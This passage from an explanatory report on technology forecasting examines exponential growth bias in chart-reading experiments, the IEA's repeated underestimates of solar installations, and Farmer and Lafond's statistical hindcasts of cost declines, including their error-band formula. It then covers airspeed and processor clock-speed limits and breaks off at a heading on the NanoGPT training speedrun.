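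Estimates made with a logarithmic axis were close to correct at a rate of 31%, and at 34% they were better than those made with a linear axis. At higher rates, the logarithmic axis had little or no advantage over a linear axis that ended at 1,000 cases, a range chosen to fit the data. People underestimated most with a linear axis that ran to 10,000, which made the early growth look almost flat. Choosing a suitable range for a linear axis therefore provides part of the benefit of a logarithmic one.

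In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion. They showed about 2,000 US residents a chart of the country's Covid-19 deaths and asked in which of two periods deaths had risen more. With a linear axis, 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% with a logarithmic axis.

When the death total stood at 39,014, participants also predicted what it would be a week later. Romano and colleagues' article *People do not understand logarithmic graphs used to visualize COVID-19* (2020) reports average predictions of 71,250 from the group shown a logarithmic axis and 63,429 from the group shown a linear one. The actual total was 54,256. Both averages were too high, so the error was not exponential growth bias.

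Romano and colleagues found that the scale also affected people's policy preferences. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* reports no such effect on support for confinement in Canada.

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues suggested that the results conflict because reading values off a chart and predicting how a curve will continue are different tasks. In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), they gave 95 students in Vilnius a chart of hypothetical daily cases in three countries, with either a linear or a logarithmic axis.

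| Task | Correct with linear axis | Correct with logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of cases on a given day | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

The logarithmic axis made the general course of the outbreak easier to predict, but many students misread its values, taking a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 to be 500 when it is about 300. When students predicted an actual number of cases, they guessed too low with the linear axis and too high with the logarithmic one.

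The same misreading could explain much of the overestimate in the US study. On a logarithmic axis labelled only at 10,000 and 100,000, someone who assumes the scale is linear would read the correct height for 54,256 deaths as about 76,000. A person could therefore extend the curve perfectly and still give a much too high number. Hutzler and colleagues had explained logarithmic scales to their volunteers beforehand, which may be why their results were better.

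A two-slide lesson in Vilnius helped some students more than others. Among computer science students shown the logarithmic chart, the share who read the number of cases correctly rose from 35% to 89%, but among language students it rose only from 50% to 58%. The charts in the second round also had more labels, which may explain part of the improvement.

### Remedies for technology forecasts

These remedies can help a technology forecaster check a forecast or explain it to others, even when a spreadsheet handles the arithmetic. The best-supported remedy is to state growth as a doubling time and count the doublings. At 40% a year, a quantity doubles almost five times in a decade, so a ten-year forecast of five times today's level is clearly too low if that growth continues. Projections at this growth rate need the exact doubling time, because Schonger and Sele's shortcut of dividing 72 by the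 percentage would make the ten-year figure 63% too high.

Forecasters can also estimate when a quantity will reach a given level and check that the date agrees with their forecast of the amount. Writing down each intermediate value shows whether the yearly increases are growing. A logarithmic chart helps them judge whether growth is compound, provided the actual figures appear beside it.

These remedies help people compound a known rate, but they cannot show whether growth will continue at that rate. The Americans who predicted Covid-19 deaths were already guessing too high, so encouraging them to compound more would probably have made their forecasts worse.

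Most of these experiments also did not require people to estimate a growth rate from noisy data. The Swiss students read the exact rate, and Hutzler and colleagues' volunteers saw smooth curves. Technology data are usually noisier, and noise made the underestimate worse in the experiment by Ciccione and colleagues. A forecaster who mistook the fast outbreak's daily growth of 26% for 20%, then compounded correctly, would predict about 231,000 infections. That is further from the truth than the median guess of the students who knew the doubling time. Restating 20% a day as a doubling time of 3.8 days would not reveal the mistake.

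## Forecasts of solar power

Solar power is the best-known case in which professional forecasters with years of data projected far too little growth. Most criticism has focused on the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises mostly wealthy countries on energy. The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* is perhaps the world's most respected energy forecast, according to pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020), but the *Outlook*'s solar projections were badly wrong year after year.

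### Projections and installations

Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch adviser on electric mobility, made the pattern famous with a chart that he updated for several years. One line shows the solar capacity installed worldwide each year, and it climbs steeply. A nearly flat line branches off it for each edition of the *Outlook*, showing that edition's forecast. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey points out in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency’s World Energy Outlook* that the agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest installations, then projected that installations would stay at about that level. Constant annual installations add a fixed amount to total capacity each year, so a flat line on the chart is a linear extrapolation of total capacity.

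The world first installed 1 gigawatt (GW) of solar capacity in a single year in 2004, according to DNV's *Energy Transition Outlook* (2022). It added 10 GW in 2010 and 100 GW in 2019. SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026) reports 664 GW of installations for 2025, while IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026) reports 698 GW, including 90 GW from expert estimates. The International Energy Agency (IEA) itself counts fewer additions, at over 600 GW, and estimates total capacity at about 2,800 GW, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026).

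| Edition and scenario | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, New Policies | Total of 197 GW in 2025 | About 2,800 GW |
| 2012, New Policies | Output of about 500 TWh in 2025 | 2,778 TWh |
| 2018, New Policies | Additions fall to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 664–698 GW in 2025 |
| 2022, Net Zero | Additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040 | 664–698 GW in 2025 |
| 2025, two scenarios | Additions average 540–650 GW a year to 2035 | Not yet known |

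The New Policies Scenario, the IEA's central scenario for most of this period, assumes that governments renew existing policies and carry out those they have announced. Under this scenario, *World Energy Outlook 2010* projected that total solar capacity would rise from 15 GW in 2008 to 57 GW in 2015, 110 GW in 2020, 197 GW in 2025 and 406 GW in 2035. The average yearly increase grows from 6 GW before 2015 to 22 GW after 2030, so the IEA was projecting compound growth at a rate that fell from 21% a year to 7%, not extrapolating linearly. Its starting point was also out of date, since the world added 10 GW in 2010 alone.

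The projection in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2012* is much closer to a straight line. Solar panels generated 32 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2010, and the central scenario projects 332 TWh for 2020 and 846 TWh for 2035. Output rises by an average of 30 TWh a year in the first decade and 34 TWh a year after that. It had risen by about 10 TWh a year between 2008 and 2010, so the agency expected the yearly gain to jump and then stay roughly level.

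Compounding at the past rate would have overestimated solar output. Output had grown by 42% a year since 2000, and continuing at that rate from 2010 would have brought it to about 6,200 TWh in 2025. Actual output was 2,778 TWh, according to GreenTech Lead's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025*. That was 5.5 times the agency's nearly linear forecast, while the compound projection was 2.2 times the actual figure.

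Some later projections were lower than a straight line, so linear extrapolation cannot fully explain them. Yearly additions in the 2013 and 2014 editions peaked at the start of the scenario and then declined, according to Energy Watch Group's *IEA creates misleading future scenarios for solar power generation*. In the 2015 edition, they stayed below the 2013 level until at least 2035. The 2018 edition had them declining to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Assuming that yearly additions would stay at their latest level would have been more accurate.

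### Production, cost and demand

Koomey's main objection is that flat installations make no sense for a product that gets cheaper as factories make more of it. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, states that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If cumulative production grows from X₀ to X, unit cost changes from C₀ to

C = C₀(X/X₀)⁻ᵇ.

The fixed percentage is called the learning rate and equals 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. Koomey puts it at 20–25% for solar panels. A learning rate of 20% corresponds to b = 0.322.

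The law is part of a feedback loop. Producing more panels lowers the cost of each one. Solar power then becomes the cheaper choice in more places, so buyers order more panels and factories expand again.

Suppose the world has 500 GW of solar capacity and adds a constant 100 GW a year. The total doubles to 1,000 GW after five years and doubles again to 2,000 GW after fifteen. With a learning rate of 20%, those two doublings reduce the cost of solar to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of its original level. Buyers would still be installing 100 GW a year despite the lower cost, so their yearly spending on it would have fallen by 36%.

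How fast additions grow depends instead on how strongly demand responds to falling costs. If each 1% fall in cost raises yearly demand by about ε%, yearly additions are proportional to X^(bε). The table shows additions in GW a year for four values of ε, with the same starting point and learning rate.

| Extra demand for each 1% fall in cost | Now | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
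|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 128 | 150 | 169 |
| 2% | 100 | 173 | 264 | 372 |
| 3.1% | 100 | 272 | 739 | 2,009 |

Growth is exponential only when bε equals 1, which requires ε to be about 3.1. With a weaker response, additions still rise every year, but by a shrinking percentage. The loop therefore makes flat additions unlikely but does not by itself guarantee compound growth. Actual additions grew from 100 GW in 2019 to 664 GW in 2025, about twice as much as in the last row. Either other factors, including government support, must also have raised demand, or demand responded even more strongly as solar became cheaper than its rivals.

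Solar costs have fallen about as fast as the growth in production would predict. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that solar energy production grew by 44% a year for 30 years. At a learning rate of 20%, costs should have fallen by about 11% a year, and they fell by roughly 10%.

This agreement does not prove that production causes the savings. When production grows by a steady percentage each year, Wright's law gives nearly the same forecasts as a rule that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two for solar panels and finds their forecasts very similar. Way and colleagues regard cumulative production mainly as a convenient proxy for research and other effort.

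### The agency's defence

The IEA presents its scenarios as showing what would follow from given policies, not as predictions. In 2006 it said its Reference Scenario showed how energy markets were likely to develop without new government measures. *World Energy Outlook 2024* (2024) similarly describes the energy outlook as too complex for a single view of the future. By this reasoning, a low figure is not a mistake if governments later adopt stronger policies.

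The 2012 edition lists solar capacity targets of 50 GW by 2020 for China and 20 GW by 2022 for India, both small by later standards. Solar power usually needed subsidies at the time, so it was reasonable to tie growth forecasts to government support.

But constant policy doesn't necessarily keep installations constant. A target in gigawatts fixes the amount installed, whereas a fixed subsidy for each panel attracts more buyers as panels get cheaper. Koomey adds that if policy had driven the earlier exponential growth, renewing the same policies should have allowed that growth to continue.

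The agency's scenarios with strong climate policies provide a better test. In the 2010 edition's 450 Scenario, which assumes policies to limit atmospheric carbon dioxide to about 450 parts per million, solar capacity reaches 748 GW in 2035. In the 2012 version, solar output reaches 1,371 TWh in the same year. The world had far exceeded both figures by 2025 without following the scenario's climate policies. Carbon dioxide emissions fall by over a fifth between 2020 and 2030 in the 2010 version, but actual emissions had yet to peak as of October 2024 (Evans and Viisainen, 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*).

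The 2022 edition's scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 was also cautious about solar. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland note in pv magazine that its yearly additions reach 657 GW only in 2040 and never exceed it. Two of the three counts for 2025 are already higher. The comparison is slightly unfair because these counts use the panels' rated output, while the agency's projections use the smaller amount delivered to the grid.

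The agency also publishes outright forecasts, which its defence does not cover. In 2021 it expected yearly solar additions to rise from almost 135 GW in 2020 to more than 160 GW by 2022, according to PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*. SolarPower Europe's growth figures imply that the world added about 244 GW in 2022. Additions therefore grew 34% a year, compared with the agency's forecast of about 9%. Extrapolating linearly instead of compounding makes little difference over two years, so most of this error came from underestimating the growth rate.

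According to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) raised its forecast for renewables by 76% between 2020 and 2022. The agency attributed the last of these increases to new policies and to the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. An earlier increase was partly a correction because the agency had overestimated the pandemic's damage. Both reasons are plausible, but neither explains a decade of low projections.

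Other organizations also underestimated solar growth. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly additions to level off at 120–125 GW through 2024. The world added about 595 GW in 2024. The research firm BloombergNEF was more accurate. In 2019 it forecast additions of 124–157 GW for 2021, and DNV counts about 150 GW added that year. Even so, BloombergNEF acknowledges that its forecasts have nearly always been close to or well below actual installations.

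The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) projected an even sharper slowdown. Its *International Energy Outlook 2016* forecast that solar capacity in the wealthy countries of the OECD would rise from 88 GW in 2012 to 169 GW in 2020, but only to 225 GW by 2040. The average yearly gain would fall from 10 GW before 2020 to under 3 GW afterwards. In OECD Europe, capacity would stay at 93 GW for a decade.

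### Cost forecasts by experts and models

Researchers have compared experts' cost forecasts with those from statistical methods that compound automatically, which helps to separate human judgement from other causes of forecast error. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared past expert forecasts and statistical forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. They generated the statistical forecasts from data available when the experts made theirs, assuming that costs fall either with cumulative production, as in Wright's law, or with time.

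The ranges from the statistical methods, which were meant to contain the true cost 90% of the time, contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the statistical methods' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The researchers caution that six related technologies over at most ten years are too little evidence to show that statistical methods are generally better.

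Both approaches nevertheless overestimated 2019 costs for five of the six technologies. The statistical methods cannot have linear extrapolation bias, because they assume that costs fall by a constant percentage. Meng and colleagues suggest that widespread policies and social and market forces had made progress faster than in the past. Psychological bias is therefore not needed to explain the part of the error that the experts shared with the statistical methods. Linear extrapolation bias, or less careful use of the data, could help explain why the experts did worse.

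Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had made them with the large models that climate researchers use to work out how the world could cut emissions. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. Costs fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade, compared with 23% in the average projection.

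Many of these models include Wright's law, so the modellers did account for compounding. They also limited how fast solar could expand and set "floor costs" below which its price could never fall. Without such limits, a model that links cost and deployment can project solar growth faster than is physically plausible. But the modellers had little evidence for the limits they chose, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors. Way and colleagues think excessively tight limits are probably an important reason for the poor projections. They also note that applying plain Wright's law in 2010 gave a far more accurate forecast of 2020 solar costs than these models or the agency did.

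Their own method applies Wright's law without a floor on costs and gives a range based on how erratic past progress has been. In a scenario where the world replaces fossil fuels by about 2050, the 95% range for solar electricity in that year is roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. This assumes that the past relationship between cost and production will hold, under which costs fall more slowly once production levels off.

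Solar costs have continued to fall faster than many forecasters projected. By 2023, large solar plants cost about $500 per kilowatt to build. A study summarized by pv magazine found that about half of the published projections for 2050 were at or above that level, and some were 30% higher. Costs do not fall every year, though. In early 2021, a shortage of polysilicon, the main raw material for panels, pushed prices up.

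### Slower growth since 2023

Yearly additions of solar capacity grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Compounding the 2023 growth rate from that year's 452 GW would have given a forecast of about 1,550 GW for 2025, more than twice the actual figure. SolarPower Europe expects additions to fall in 2026, for the first time in over two decades, and to grow again from 2027.

The popular version of Hoekstra's chart can encourage this mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which warns against predicting slowdowns too early, describes solar deployment as growing at the same rate every year. But growth averaged about 47% a year while additions rose from 1 to 10 GW, 29% while they rose from 10 to 100 GW, and 37% from then until 2025.

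Limits on solar growth that forecasters built into their models too early may now be starting to matter. According to pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026), the cost of panels is no longer the main obstacle in a growing number of countries. Developers there struggle to get permits and connect to crowded grids, and they risk having to switch off their panels or sell power at negative prices when the sun is strong. Installed panels could now supply over 10% of electricity demand in 35 countries, up from 18 in 2023.

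In its 2025 edition, the agency again projected nearly flat additions, averaging 540 GW a year to 2035 in one scenario and 650 GW in the other, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. Similar projections failed before, but this time installations have slowed. Lopez and colleagues instead expect yearly additions to reach 1,000 GW by 2030 and possibly 3,000 GW during the 2030s.

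### Causes of the miss

According to the agency's own modelling, policy assumptions explain only a small part of the error. In the 2010 edition, the midpoint of the 450 Scenario's figures for 2020 and 2030 implies about 310 GW of solar capacity in 2025. This is 1.6 times the New Policies figure, while actual capacity was about 14 times the New Policies figure. On a logarithmic scale, the strongest policies the agency modelled would have closed about a sixth of the gap between that forecast and actual capacity. Policy's true share of the error is probably larger, because early subsidies paid for much of the production that made panels cheap, and the agency's model may have understated this effect.

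Model constraints probably account for more. The evidence is good for the climate models, where researchers have identified specific floor costs that turned out to be wrong. The evidence for the agency's model is indirect. Koomey suspects that the model limits the share of solar and wind power on the grid, and Lopez and colleagues think it leaves out cheap ways to store or use surplus electricity. Neither shows how much these features lowered the projections.

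Institutional caution is also a likely cause. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz, in *Is solar power getting cheaper*, that experts risk getting "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years. Costs fell by almost exactly that much between 2010 and 2020. Caution would also help explain why the agency kept correcting the starting point of its projections but, for years, not their shape.

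Exponential growth bias may have affected the limits modellers chose. A modeller who finds steep growth implausible will be inclined to tighten a constraint until the curve flattens, and colleagues who share that intuition will accept the result. No one has measured how often this happened, so the bias is a plausible contributor but not an established main cause. Removing it would not have made the forecasts accurate, because even the statistical methods expected costs to fall too slowly.

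## A statistical test on dozens of past technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested compound projection on 53 technologies, forecasting all of them by the same rule and counting misses in both directions. This is a fairer test than solar power alone, which critics picked because its forecasts were so poor. They also derived how large the errors should be, so that a forecaster can give a range as well as a single figure.

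### Standing in the past

Farmer and Lafond began with yearly costs or prices for 66 products, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. The list includes transistors, wind turbines, milk, beer and many industrial chemicals. Four electronic components and DNA sequencing became 30–57% cheaper each year, and the rest became 1–11% cheaper.

They tested their rule by hindcasting, which means making forecasts using only the data up to some past year and comparing them with what happened later. Each forecast used only six consecutive yearly prices. They then moved forward a year and repeated the process. The 34 prices for solar panels allow 406 forecasts, and all the technologies together gave 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years.

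### The forecast and its error band

The model treats the natural logarithm of a product's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. Without the shocks, the cost would change by the same percentage every year, so the model is compound projection with noise added. A drift of −0.10 multiplies the cost by e^(−0.10), or 0.905, each year, a fall of 9.5%.

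To make a forecast, one estimates the drift as the average yearly change over the last m years, then adds it once for each future year. The forecast for h years ahead is

ŷ = yₜ + h(yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ)/m.

This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and h independent shocks, each with variance K², have a total variance of hK². The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because past shocks affected it. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies that error by h, which multiplies its variance by h². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up to

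K²(h + h²/m).

The second term exceeds the first once the horizon h is longer than m. For a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes, the bracket is 10 + 20, so two-thirds of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the drift. With 33 yearly changes, the bracket is about 10 + 3. The forecaster must also estimate K from the same data, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This doubles the error when m is 5 and adds 7% when m is 33.

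Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage raises the price by 10%, the next forecast starts from the higher price. The usual alternative is to fit a trend line to all past data and assume the price will return to it. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

### How the hindcasts turned out

The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting a share θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year. At long horizons, this multiplies the variance of the errors by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.9 when θ is 0.63.

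With θ at 0.63, the model matched the size of the errors at almost every horizon from one year to twenty, and the errors of all 53 technologies followed the predicted bell-shaped distribution. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to produce the match in size, which weakens it as evidence. Averaging estimates from the individual series gave 0.25, which made the predicted errors too small. But adjusting a single number could not have made the predicted errors grow at the right pace over twenty horizons, so the evidence for the shape of the band is good.

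At long horizons, progress was slightly slower than projected. Up to 11 years ahead, the difference could easily be chance. Beyond that, there is some evidence of real bias, but it comes from fewer technologies. Compound projection therefore tended to guess slightly too high, whereas the solar forecasters had systematically guessed too low.

Using more years of data reduced the forecast errors about as much as the formula predicts for a constant drift. If rates of progress had varied a lot over time, old data would have been misleading and short histories would have given more accurate forecasts.

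### A forecast for solar panels, scored

Farmer and Lafond also forecast the future price of solar panels. Panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and their price had a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 over 33 yearly changes. The central forecast for 2023 is therefore 0.82 × e^(−1), or $0.30 per watt.

The basic formula gives a variance of 0.15² × (10 + 100/33) = 0.29 for the ten-year error. Allowing for runs of shocks raises this to 0.53, a standard deviation of 0.73. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations, or 1.43, on either side, and e^1.43 is about 4.2. Dividing and multiplying $0.30 by 4.2 gives a range of $0.07 to $1.26.

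Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the 2023 price at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or roughly $0.23 in 2013 dollars. That is about a quarter below the central forecast and well inside the forecast range. The range was so wide that a miss was unlikely, so this one success is weak evidence that its width is right. Baumgärtner and Farmer also report that renewable energy costs have mostly fallen within the method's 95% forecast ranges.

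Linear extrapolation does much worse, and whether it errs high or low depends on which measure is extrapolated. On the fitted trend, the price fell by 8.6 cents in the year to 2013, while the capacity a dollar buys rose by 0.116 watts. The table extends each yearly change forward and converts the result to dollars per watt.

| Year | Constant percentage | 95% range | Line through price | Line through watts per dollar |
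|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20–1.25 | $0.39 | $0.56 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07–1.26 | −$0.04 | $0.42 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02–1.13 | −$0.65 | $0.31 |

A straight line through the price of panels reaches zero by 2023, while a line through watts per dollar gives a price 80% too high. The industry quotes prices in dollars per watt, so forecasters who extrapolated linearly would have predicted that costs would fall too fast, but most published forecasts had them falling too slowly. Simple linear extrapolation of the price therefore could not have caused these errors. Exponential growth bias in its broader form could still be involved, since the Utrecht students also predicted too gentle a fall.

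An outdated starting figure explains part of the remaining gap. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their method with about 570 projections from 13 of the models that climate researchers use. For solar in 2040, 85% of the projections had higher costs than the method's central forecast. Many started from a current cost that was too high, and correcting it made most of them consistent with the method's forecasts.

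### Projecting by production or by time

A forecaster who believes Wright's law would project costs from cumulative production instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, by Lafond, Farmer and colleagues, compares the two methods in hindcasts on 51 of the same technologies. Projecting from production was only slightly more accurate, mostly at the longest horizons, where there are few forecasts.

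That comparison favoured the forecasts based on production, because Lafond and colleagues supplied the true future production figures. A real forecaster would have to predict those figures too, and could easily lose the small advantage.

The two methods nearly agree for solar panels and for any other product whose cumulative production grows steadily. Such steady growth is common because one bad year barely changes a cumulative total. When annual production grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production fluctuates only about a fifth as much as the growth rate of annual production.

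The two methods will disagree once production growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer project that solar electricity will cost $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if they extrapolate the time trend, and $12–15 if they extrapolate from production under plausible paths away from fossil fuels. They consider it unsettled which method is better. Evidence from the Second World War suggests that extra demand lowers costs, but a time trend predicted wartime costs about as well as production did.

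### Which technologies enter the data

Lafond and colleagues warn that their data probably have a strong sample bias. The series come from published studies of falling costs, and researchers doing such studies look for products that got cheaper. Products that failed after a few years are also likely to be missing, because they have no long price history.

The test for a clear fall in cost is a second source of selection. Farmer and Lafond applied it to each complete series, including the years they then forecast. It removed 13 products, among them nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol and maize. A forecaster at the time could not have known which products would pass, so the hindcasts probably understate how often progress stops. Farmer and Lafond repeated part of the analysis on random halves of the data and got similar results, but this check cannot measure the effect of products that were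 missing from the start.

About three-quarters of the 53 series cover chemicals and metals. Many of these end in 1972 because they come from a book published that year, so they miss the oil shock of 1973, which made the raw materials for plastics much more expensive.

Farmer and Lafond note that expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Experts underestimated progress in solar power and overestimated it in nuclear power, and it is hard to explain both errors with a single bias about growth.

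Forecasting a constant percentage decline also fails when a large part of the cost is fixed. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the cost of installing and connecting them has not fallen. If the two parts start equal, the total falls by 2% in the first year but by only 1.1% a year after 25 years. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind electricity to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar farms, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year. Coal power has a similar floor because fuel makes up about 40% of its cost, and Farmer and Lafond found no long-term trend in the price of coal over 150 years.

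A total can also hide a change in the product itself. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) warns that any cost formula is likely to fail when the technology changes substantially. Hindcasts account for such changes only to the extent that they appear in the surviving data series.

### Airspeed records

The data also consist almost entirely of costs. Measures of performance, such as aircraft speed, can run into physical limits more directly.

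According to The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, in 1953 the US Air Force plotted the history of the fastest aircraft and extended the curve, which reached orbital speed within four years. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, but it did so with a rocket, a different technology from the aircraft on the curve. The official aircraft record at the end of that year was 1,208 miles per hour (mph), about 7% of orbital speed. The essay, which takes the story from the writer Damien Broderick, nevertheless treats the forecast as a triumph for extrapolation.

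| Period | Official record, start to end (mph) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1906–1913 | 26 to 127 | 26% |
| 1913–1923 | 127 to 267 | 8% |
| 1923–1934 | 267 to 441 | 5% |
| 1934–1953 | 441 to 755 | 3% |
| 1953–1965 | 755 to 2,070 | 9% |
| 1965–1976 | 2,070 to 2,193 | 0.5% |

Aircraft speed never compounded at a steady rate for long, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* treats the series as linear. By its count, the airspeed record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until just before 1956 and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. The current record was set in 1976.

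No simple extrapolation predicted both changes in the trend. A forecaster in 1953 who added 16 mph a year would have predicted about 940 mph for 1965, and one who compounded at 3% would have predicted about 1,050 mph. The actual record was twice the compounded figure. In 1965, adding 129 mph a year would have given about 3,500 mph for 1976, and compounding at 9% would have given about 5,500 mph. Compounding was slightly more accurate than linear extrapolation for 1965 and much less accurate for 1976.

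Heat was the main physical obstacle to higher speeds. Air heats an aircraft's skin roughly in proportion to the square of its speed, so each gain in speed requires better materials than the last. A 1950s newsletter of the Aircraft Industries Association, a US trade group, recommended magnesium-thorium alloys for the 350–750 degrees that aircraft and missiles encounter between 1,000 and 2,200 mph. The newsletter expressed confidence that the industry would break the "heat barrier", but the speed record stopped rising almost exactly at the top of that range.

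The limit was not absolute, since a rocket plane reached 4,519 mph in 1967. According to the foreword to a history by Hallion (2022), research in the 1960s made routine flight at more than five times the speed of sound seem close, but that never happened. Presumably, few missions justified the expense.

### Processor clock speed

Raising a processor's clock speed, the number of cycles it runs per second, was the main way of making computers faster from the mid-1980s until about 2004. Around 2002, when the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 2.2 gigahertz (GHz), Intel expected to ship 10–20 GHz processors by the end of the decade, according to Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors*. That required clock speeds to grow 21–32% a year, a rate that would have produced chips of about 26–80 GHz by 2015.

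The low end of Intel's forecast range for 2010 was 10 GHz, but the fastest chips of 2015 ran at only about half that speed. The evidence for this is informal. Readers commenting on AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* in 2015 and 2016 could name no chip on sale faster than about 5–5.5 GHz. An increase from 2.2 GHz to that speed is growth of roughly 7% a year.

Heat was again the obstacle. A chip's power use is proportional to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage. For decades, smaller transistors ran at lower voltages, which offset the extra heat from faster clocks. When engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, every increase in speed made the chip hotter.

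Intel's technology chief, Pat Gelsinger, had anticipated this in his 2001 conference address *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, which warned of "fundamental power limitations". The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reports the underlying calculation that, on the existing design path, chips would be as hot as a nuclear reactor by the end of the decade and as hot as the sun's surface by 2015. Gelsinger suggested putting several processors on one chip instead, which is what the industry did. The number of transistors per chip kept compounding while clock speed levelled off.

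### When to assume a constant percentage

Gelsinger found the limit by extrapolating the use of a resource the trend consumed. The same check works for solar and wind power. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if both kept growing at current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth must slow before then. Farmer and Lafond did not apply such a check in 2015, when they remarked that the existing trend could take solar to 20% of world energy consumption by 2027. In 2025 solar supplied only a few per cent of that consumption. Their cost forecast succeeded, but the simple projection of deployment was far too high.

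If a product's unit cost has fallen by a fairly steady percentage for a decade or more, and no large part of that cost is fixed, it is therefore a sound default to assume that the cost will keep falling at a constant percentage rate. Assuming a constant percentage rate is less safe for speed, size or market share, and for forecasts so far ahead that the trend would require an impossible amount of power, money or customers.

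The band should be wider for technologies that improve faster. Farmer and Lafond found that K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the size of the drift. The table combines this relationship with their error formula, using θ = 0.63. Dividing and multiplying the central forecast by an entry gives the two ends of a 95% range. The entries for ten yearly changes are approximate.

| Rate of progress | Yearly changes observed | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
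|---|---|---|---|
| Cost falls 10% a year | 10 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Cost falls 10% a year | 30 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Performance per dollar grows 40% a year | 10 | 9 | 41 |
| Performance per dollar grows 40% a year | 30 | 6 | 16 |

These are averages across technologies, so a series that has been unusually smooth or erratic needs its own K. Because of how researchers selected the data, a cautious forecaster would also allow for some extra chance that progress stops.

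For a fast-improving technology, the ten-year forecast range is wide enough to include the linear forecast. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows 40% a year has a central forecast of 2,893 after ten years, while adding 40 a year gives 500. Even if the forecast uses 30 years of data and the trend continues, the outcome has about a one-in-ten chance of being 500 or less. The linear forecast is still a poor central estimate, but a single outcome near it would not show that growth had stopped compounding.

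## Small improvements that multiply: training a small language model faster

A price series such as the one for solar panels shows only the combined effect of thousands of improvements. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, lists each improvement with its date and the training time it saved, so anyone can check whether small gains multiply and whether they shrink over time.

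### The records

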